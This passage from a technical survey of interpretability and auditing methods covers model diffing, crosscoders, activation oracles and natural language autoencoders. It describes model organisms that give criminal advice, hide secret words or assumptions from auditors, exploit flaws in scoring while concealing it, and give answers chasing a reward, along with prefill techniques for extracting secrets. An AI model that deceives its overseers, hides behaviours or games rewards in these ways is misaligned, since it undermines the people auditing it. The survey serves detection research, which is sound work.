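| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent was much better at finding the subject of the training than at working out exactly what the model had learned. Before sending any prompts, it recognised the bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

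*Diff Mining*, a related method, compares the two models' logits, so it doesn't need their activations. It lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more or less likely, and this list also reveals the subject of the fine-tuning when the models are run on unrelated text.

### Why broad training may leave fewer traces

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error slightly by representing baking regardless of what the text is about.

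They tested this by removing the trace. At each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the average difference $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value:

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{ft}} - \frac{(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}})\cdot\bar{\delta}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}\,\bar{\delta}$$

This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but no more than when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

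Adding just 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 about a false fact made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The smallest Llama model also learned the false facts less well from the mixture, but the other two mostly still learned them. A model can therefore learn a false fact without leaving a trace that this method can detect.

This is a problem for using the method on commercial models, which are usually trained on many kinds of data. When Minder and colleagues tried it on ordinary chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, they found little or no trace. Training on a broader specialist subject left a partial trace. They warn that the method's success on narrow model organisms may be weak evidence that it will work on realistic updates.

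### Emergent misalignment and persona latents

OpenAI's *Persona Features* study, published in June 2025, started from emergent misalignment, a behaviour that the researchers could already produce and measure. They produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in subjects like health, law and car maintenance. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank.

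To find the cause, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* combines activation differences with a sparse autoencoder:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and record the average activity of each of 2.1 million latents.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activity rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, grade its answers, and keep the ten latents that produce the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Check that steering the fine-tuned models the opposite way reduces their misalignment.
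4. Read the texts on which the ten latents are most active to work out what they represent.

The "toxic persona" latent, number 10 in the ranking, had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responds to role-play jailbreaks. Several of the other nine latents are related to sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

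"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Activating a character who gives bad advice is an easy way to fit fine-tuning examples of bad advice, but that character also behaves badly in other situations. Some evidence comes from reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. These models sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in the working they wrote before answering.

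No single latent explains all the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's misbehaviour matched the effects of any one latent.

The toxic persona latent was useful as an early warning. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score became positive at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers already knew which latent to watch. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, four of the persona latents were still in the top 100, but someone would still have had to know what to grade in the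 steering step.

It took only about 120 examples of secure code to reduce misalignment to 0.1% in the model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although the original fault was unrelated to health. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health advice mostly stopped the fault from spreading to other subjects. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original levels.

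### Latents that became less active

Searching only for increased activity misses anything that fine-tuning suppressed. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupre la Tour examined the 1,000 latents whose activity had fallen most. The largest fall was in what he calls the "assistant persona" latent, which is most active on explanatory, consumer-oriented text and at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Strengthening this latent reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Every other latent that reduced misalignment also made the answers less coherent.

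Many of the latents that could repair the misaligned models had little effect when weakened in the original model. The toxic persona latent affected both, causing misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reducing it when weakened in the misaligned ones. Dupre la Tour therefore describes the misaligned personas as active drivers of misalignment and the helpful ones as protection against it. A developer could suppress the misaligned personas or restore the helpful ones.

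As with the heads that name the task, a successful repair does not show what caused the fault. The second-strongest of the listed repairing latents is most active on sad news and words like "tragic", and it is not obvious why a lack of grief would lead a model to recommend crime. Pushing the model towards a serious tone may just make it less likely to answer like a villain.

*Persona Features* acknowledges that this was a fairly easy case. The researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was likely to be one of the largest. They expect that longer training may need other tools, such as crosscoders.

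### One dictionary for two models

OpenAI trained its sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations, so the autoencoder may have no latent for a concept that appeared during fine-tuning. One solution is to continue training the autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. A crosscoder instead learns a single set of latents from both models.

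Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied crosscoders to Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. For a text $x$, the crosscoder calculates a single activity $f_j(x)$ for each latent $j$ from both models' activations. It then rebuilds each model's activation with separate directions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

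If both models use a concept, both of its directions should have a substantial length. If only the chat model uses it, the base direction contributes nothing, and training should shrink it to zero. Researchers compare the lengths with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

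Equal lengths give 0.5. Lengths of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model give $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975$. Minder and colleagues count latents with values above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

### Latents that only look new

The original crosscoders produced many chat-only latents that the base model also used. The problem comes from the penalty that keeps most latents inactive, which for each latent is proportional to

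$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

This can delete a concept that is weakly present in the base model. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1, its correct base direction has length 0.1, and the penalty has weight 0.3. Setting the direction to zero adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the squared reconstruction error but saves $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$ in penalty. Training therefore removes the direction, and the latent appears to be new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

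The penalty can also split one concept in two, an artefact they call latent decoupling. The crosscoder could represent a shared concept with one latent that has a direction for each model, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same texts. The directions' lengths add up to the same total either way, so the penalty does not favour the single shared latent, which is the accurate representation. The researchers found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions. In other cases, several base latents together can take the place of the single base-only latent.

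To find the false latents, they test how well a chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They calculate the multiplier

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

and divide it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Repeating the test on the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the rebuilt part detects decoupling. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original type of crosscoder failed these tests.

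The proposed correction replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. This does not directly push a direction to shrink. It also discourages duplicates, because two latents for one concept take up two of the limited places. Most of the chat-only latents found with BatchTopK passed the tests. They include latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons to refuse a request.

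Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-word probabilities were from the real chat model's. For the first few words of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and adding the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed no more of the gap than those with the lowest.

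Over whole answers, the part of the chat activations that even the corrected crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as its latents did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from one that already existed but now becomes active on different texts.

Researchers have also used the method on ordinary updates. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues compared Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further on people's preferences, and found that the concepts the later version gained mainly strengthened safety mechanisms.

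### Crosscoders for small changes

A crosscoder may also miss a small change from narrow fine-tuning, even one that greatly affects behaviour. When only a few latents can be active at once, the crosscoder uses them for common concepts, because these reduce the reconstruction error most.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for concepts that the models do not share. Besides rebuilding each model's activation, these latents must predict the difference between them. If $a$ and $b$ are the original and fine-tuned activations, training also minimises

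$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved latents and the two matrices hold their directions in each model. To make small differences easier to detect, the training data include general prompts with answers that one of the two models wrote, which both models then process. A simpler alternative, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares with a crosscoder, is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on $b - a$.

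Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten model organisms tested. An earlier design that reserves some latents for shared concepts succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a limit of 400 active latents did so on four. One organism had been trained to claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model rejected this claim, but agreed with it when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the latent. This suggests that fine-tuning made an existing direction more active instead of creating a new one.

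A method designed to detect small differences might find them where there are none. To check for this, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means a latent is equally strong in both, all the reserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected the model's behaviour.

Delta-Crosscoder's added complexity may not be worthwhile for these model organisms. Subtracting activations and having an agent interpret the result earned similar grades on emergent misalignment and false facts, equal grades on the guessing game, and better grades on the model with a preference for cats. The grading procedures differed, so small gaps mean little. Delta-Crosscoder needs no agent to question the model, but it needs about 200 million tokens of training data. All ten organisms belong to families that Minder and colleagues had found to leave strong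 traces, so the results don't show how well Delta-Crosscoder would work after broader training.

### Comparing only the outputs

People can also compare two models by reading their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues automated this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They gave both models 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Their software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

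They judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis names the right model. They compared the method with one that also uses a sparse autoencoder, on three pairs of models:

| Models compared | What the output-only method found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B and a version trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice (100% accuracy, 3.4% frequency), invented facts, much shorter answers | Some finance-specific patterns |
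| Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume that the user is female | Shorter answers and more invented facts | The assumption about gender |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and structured formatting | An explicit description of the increase in mathematical notation |

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall, and language-model raters found their hypotheses about equally interesting. The output-only method described behaviour in more general terms. For example, it produced the hypothesis that the newer Gemini version "uses tables", while the autoencoder method's hypothesis referred to the characters that draw them. A direct count confirmed the change, finding tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

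Both methods in this comparison had access only to text, so the result is not evidence that looking inside a model adds nothing. The autoencoder method passed the two models' finished answers through a separate "reader" model and counted which of the reader's latents were active. It never used the activations of the two models under study.

The agent experiment in the first table comes closest to testing internal access in these studies. Activation differences raised the agents' success rate from 39% to 91%. But the agents without the differences sent at most 50 prompts, while Kempf and colleagues used 1,000, so the experiment may understate what output comparison can do.

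Neither method found the gender assumption. Kempf and colleagues checked the model's answers to their prompts and found that none stated it, but few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. Their scores cover only the hypotheses a method produces, so the scores can't measure how many differences it misses. They don't consider either method reliable enough to serve as a safety audit on its own.

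Better-chosen prompts help find rare behaviours. In Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent writes its own prompts, compares several answers from each model, and revises its hypotheses over up to ten rounds. It rarely reported a difference between identical models. When comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash, it found that the newer model kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne". In tests with planted behaviours, such as replying in French to short prompts, it was better at finding the behaviour than at finding what triggered it. This agent also missed the gender assumption.

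### Side effects and reference models

The agent did find side effects of the training in the gender model. The model wrote shorter answers, formatted them less, and no longer mentioned that it was an AI when a user's safety was at risk. Each side effect probably has its own internal change. An investigator who ranks latents by how much they changed could easily put one for short answers above one for the user's gender.

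A latent's activation can also change as a result of the behaviour. Once a model has written a hostile sentence, latents for hostile text become active as it processes its own words, whatever made it start. A latent that causes the behaviour may also change very little, if it was already active and the fine-tuned model relies on it more heavily. This is one reason attribution found more latents that could control misalignment than comparing activations did. Even Delta-Crosscoder's short lists needed checking, because when Kassem and colleagues tested the top three latents for each organism, in most cases only the first affected the behaviour.

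*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors look for, and proposes comparing weights instead. For each weight matrix, the method keeps only the strongest single direction in the difference between the two models, because there is evidence that the planted behaviours are concentrated in that direction.

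These comparisons all need a closely related model, though not necessarily the version immediately before the update. When Minder's team compared models that had learned false facts with the base models, from before chat training, their agent did about as well as it did with the chat models. But an outside auditor may receive only the finished model, and a developer may find that every version it kept already had the fault.

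Unrelated models are harder to compare because their activations do not correspond number by number. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare a standard transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder reproduced about 87% of the variation in the activations, but the study did not check whether its features were meaningful. The paper concludes that the method still needs significant work for models with different structures.

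Another option is to train a reference model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a public model, possibly from a different family, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger should be absent from that text, so the reference does not learn it. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and looks for prompts where their activations differ. This can reveal the behaviour only if one of the prompts contains the trigger. The activations may also differ simply because a prompt is unlike the harmless text, an ambiguity that also affects anomaly scores.

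## Translating activations into written explanations

Patchscope, described in the previous section, uses a model to put an inserted vector into words without training it to do so. Researchers now also train models for this task. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question. Both can work from a single transcript, but language models write fluent, plausible English whether or not the activation supports it.

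### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study. Suppose an investigator has three activations from layer 18 of a model that has just read a film review. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer:

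$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The remaining layers then run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ without changing its direction. If $h_i$ has length 5 and $v_i$ has length 40, the software divides $v_i$ by 8 before adding it. One oracle can therefore accept vectors of different sizes, including activations from several layers and differences between two models. An earlier method replaced $h_i$ instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that at this layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

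The training uses about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a short stretch of text and must produce the words just before or after it. Any text can supply such examples. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the last 64,000, the oracle answers questions about a system prompt it can't see, such as what tone the assistant is using. For a model with eight billion parameters, training takes about ten hours on one GPU. The oracle can then also interpret activations from fine-tuned versions of that model without further training.

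### Models that keep a secret

An oracle is most useful if it can report something that the model won't say. To test this, researchers need models with known secrets, and Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds:

- A Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.
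- A side-constraint model receives an ordinary request along with a second instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that makes text unreadable to people. It obeys both, for example by answering the request in Polish, but won't reveal the encoded instruction.
- A user-gender model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender.

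Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. When they asked a Taboo model for hints about any word, for instance, it tended to choose the secret one. The Taboo and gender models learned from small datasets, which could have left the unrealistically clear traces described in the previous section. To prevent this, the team added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

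In these tests, a smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the output of one method. It then had one guess at the word or the gender, or five at the encoded instruction. The white-box methods supplied material such as the top words from the logit lens or the most distinctive sparse autoencoder latents. In one black-box method, the software wrote the start of the tested model's reply ("My secret is:") and let the model continue. In another, the tested model had to write the user's next message, on the theory that the training for secrecy applied mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation. Methods that supplied the start of a message worked best in all three settings. White-box methods also helped the auditor, but less.

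Karvonen and colleagues removed the auditor and questioned their oracle directly. They first asked each model for its secret, which the model deflected, and then passed the model's activations to the oracle. For the Taboo models, they asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also beat the white-box methods on the side constraints (59% to 52%) and on gender (about 97%). It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three tests.

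The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the oracles. The earlier methods relied on an auditor model with four or eight billion parameters to interpret their output, while the oracles were copies of models with nine and 70 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues also wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. A single activation from the start of the assistant's turn worked best for the Taboo models, but activations from the full prompt worked better for the side constraints. In a real audit, nobody knows the answer in advance, so nobody can choose the best question or activations this way.

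Even so, the oracles recovered information that was not in the text. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about a hundred fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

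### Oracles on ordinary behaviour

All these tests use models with planted knowledge. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) tried Karvonen's published oracles mainly on the ordinary reasoning of Qwen 3 32B and found them much less useful.

One problem was that the oracle's answers were often vague. Researchers asked it 77 questions about the model's reasoning on 33 problems in subjects like geometry and physics, and judged 49.4% of the answers generic. An answer such as "the model is uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation" fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer described the model's uncertainty about how many fish were in a pond.

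The oracle also failed to recover arithmetic that the model had done silently. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen sums to answer immediately and asked the oracle which number Qwen was about to give. The oracle replied "the number 10" for four sums whose correct answers were -8369, 909, 2408 and 138. It gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1. The team didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's less likely answers. An investigator would often want to know what a model has calculated silently, such as whether Opus 4.6 had worked out the sum before calling the rigged code tool.

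Another test used prompts on which Qwen reliably changes its answer when the user hints at a preference, but never mentions the hint in its reasoning. Auditors look for this kind of inconsistency. The oracle had to tell ten runs with the hint from ten without. Its AUROC was at most 0.60, not far above guessing. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but that figure is probably too high because the team tested the probe on its training data.

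An oracle's correct answers can also be misleading, because it may simply paraphrase the text around the activation, which an investigator could read in the transcript. This problem is called text inversion, and it can arise because much of an oracle's training consists of recovering nearby words. To test for it, Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems in which one problem left out a necessary fact. They then inserted identical words into the model's reasoning on both problems and gave the oracle only the activations at those words. An oracle that detects more than the text should answer differently for the two problems, but in 53 of 54 cases it gave the same verdict for both on whether information was missing.

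The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, because it began as a copy of the model under study. On topics that Chinese models are trained to lie about, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. Running an oracle without activations is therefore a sensible check on any answer it gives.

The oracles did better at detecting weak steering in a single direction. When the team steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before another language model could detect any change in the text. Jakkli and colleagues think this may explain the good results on secret-keeping models, because fine-tuning a model to have one peculiarity may work much like adding a constant vector to its activations. If so, those results provide little evidence about how well an oracle would explain a fault with a less uniform internal cause.

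*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) addresses these problems by changing the training data. The oracles are trained on text that the model itself wrote, and on questions they can't answer by repeating nearby words. The abstract reports "modest but significant improvements" on vagueness and invention. In *Building better activation oracles*, a less formal account of the same project, the team calls the gains in capability marginal but says the oracles are much easier to use.

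The wording of a question also affects an oracle's answer, which is a problem when the oracle is used to investigate models that are themselves sensitive to wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude models and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered the oracles' test scores by about 10%. One pair of questions was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", the second of which suggests an answer. Training the oracles on a single narrow set of questions probably made them more sensitive to wording.

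### Oracles that learn not to report a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model an auditor suspects can make the oracle worse at reporting exactly what the auditor is looking for, even though this seems a natural way to get the oracle used to that model's activations.

They trained Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B with five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book), then trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from each Taboo model. All the oracles answered the same training questions. For Taboo models that had learned only from the word game and gave helpful hints, the oracles named the secret word this often:

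| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A Taboo model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A Taboo model with the same secret word | 35% |

The failure was mostly specific to the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva also made one model with the secret "leaf" and another with "moon". The oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse.

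The oracles still represented the word they failed to report. A probe on a late layer of the oracle could usually identify it, although the logit lens ranked it poorly. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes from training in the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the word became much more likely again. A plausible explanation is that every training example contained some trace of the secret, but the trace was almost never relevant to the answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The experiments don't establish this, and they cover only one base model and five words. The differences were also smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret.

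An auditor can avoid the problem by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model that lacks the fault. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* points out that such a version may not exist, because some unwanted behaviours already appear in the first stage of training. It reports that oracles trained from two models with planted quirks, one about Italian food and the other about military submarines, rarely identified the quirk of the model they came from.

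### How a natural language autoencoder learns

An investigator who asks the oracle whether a model believes its user is Russian has already suggested a plausible answer. It would also have been hard to know to ask this when an early version of Opus 4.6 replied to English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed NLAs to describe an activation without such a cue. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

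An NLA's two models both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. It needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a linear step that turns its last activation into the rebuilt one.

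An ordinary language model has never received one of its own late activations as an input token, so the verbalizer writes nonsense at first. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and save the activation at the last token of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each passage and writes a short summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next words. These summaries are guesses about the activation, because Claude sees only the text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

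Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries with the NLA's own descriptions. Each step works roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of activations $h$ from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions $z$ of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn every description into a vector $\text{AR}(z)$, and measure its squared distance from $h$.
4. Adjust the verbalizer so that descriptions with small errors become more likely.
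5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its vectors move closer to the originals.

Both models are therefore trying to reduce the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\Big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\text{AV}(h)$ is the verbalizer's distribution over descriptions of $h$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The verbalizer also has a KL penalty, which in this kind of training usually lowers the reward as a model's word choices drift from those of its starting version. This helps keep the text readable.

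The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Take just two activations, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0)$. Their average is $(0.8, 0.4)$, and each lies at a squared distance of $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.20$ from it. If the reconstructor produces $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0.9, 0.3)$, the squared errors are 0.02 and 0.10, with an average of 0.06. The score is then $1 - 0.06/0.20 = 0.70$.

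The warm start alone usually gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of words for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

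### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true. The two models could develop a shared private code, or the verbalizer could write whatever Claude would have guessed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several tests to find out what the descriptions contain.

Some tests used activations that ought to encode a known fact, such as a user's occupation that the text implies. Another model then tried to recover the fact from the NLA's description. Scores on these tests rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they don't show that an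 NLA finds anything a reader would miss.

To look for a private code, the researchers altered the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, although these changes would have broken a code that depended on particular words or their order. Cutting each description to two or three sentences lowered the score more, but that also removes ordinary information. A private code is still a real risk, because in early runs without the warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text while their scores kept rising.

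The researchers could also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. They had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", which it normally finishes with "rabbit". At the line break between the two lines, before the model has written any of the second, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and passed both versions of the description to the reconstructor. They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two vectors:

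$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

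The steering vector in this experiment may just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model was planning, because the edited text contains that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. It uses the prompt from the first section in which Opus 4.6 gives an even number because the instructions offer a reward for one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in those instructions. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, but steering with the resulting vector made the model give them more often than steering with a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depends on the size of the reward and other small details, and it doesn't seem to appear when people use the model through Anthropic's public service.

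NLAs may also work better than oracles when they are built from a model that is itself suspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from an invented study. The NLA's own training text didn't include the study, but its descriptions increasingly referred to the flaws as training went on, and some named the study. This result comes from one model, and it depended on the layer. NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits the model had learned, but not the idea that connected them.

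### Invented details

An NLA described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. That is a real chronicle of the right dynasty, but the passage doesn't refer to it. Errors like this are common. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic reported that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the theme of a text were supported, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about finer details.

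Most of the false claims are related to the text. A reconstructor given the name of the wrong Korean chronicle can probably still produce a vector close to the right one, so training does little to correct the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim hurt more if it was related to the text. These differences hold on average but are too noisy to be used to judge whether any one claim is true.

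Repetition is a more practical guide to which claims are true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of them were more likely to be true. An invented name often varies from one token to the next, while a theme that the model represents tends to persist. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to details that recur. When Opus 4.6 was switching languages, for instance, the NLA's descriptions referred to the target language well before the model wrote a word in it, and references to other languages stayed close to zero.

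All of these checks cover claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the transcript. Investigators care most about claims about the model, such as that it suspects a test, and the transcript can't confirm those. It is reasonable to expect that their themes are also reliable and their details unreliable, but nobody can confirm this directly. The verbalizer could also draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe has far less room to do.

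### Starting from false explanations

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the descriptions depend on Claude's guesses in the warm start. The team trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code and changed only the instructions for writing the summaries.

Some changes disappeared quickly. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, but after 200 steps only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. Words that carry no information about the activation use up the verbalizer's limited space.

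For the false summaries, the team told Claude to make statements that were related to the text but entirely untrue, and later had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the NLA's claims about new passages were true.

| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
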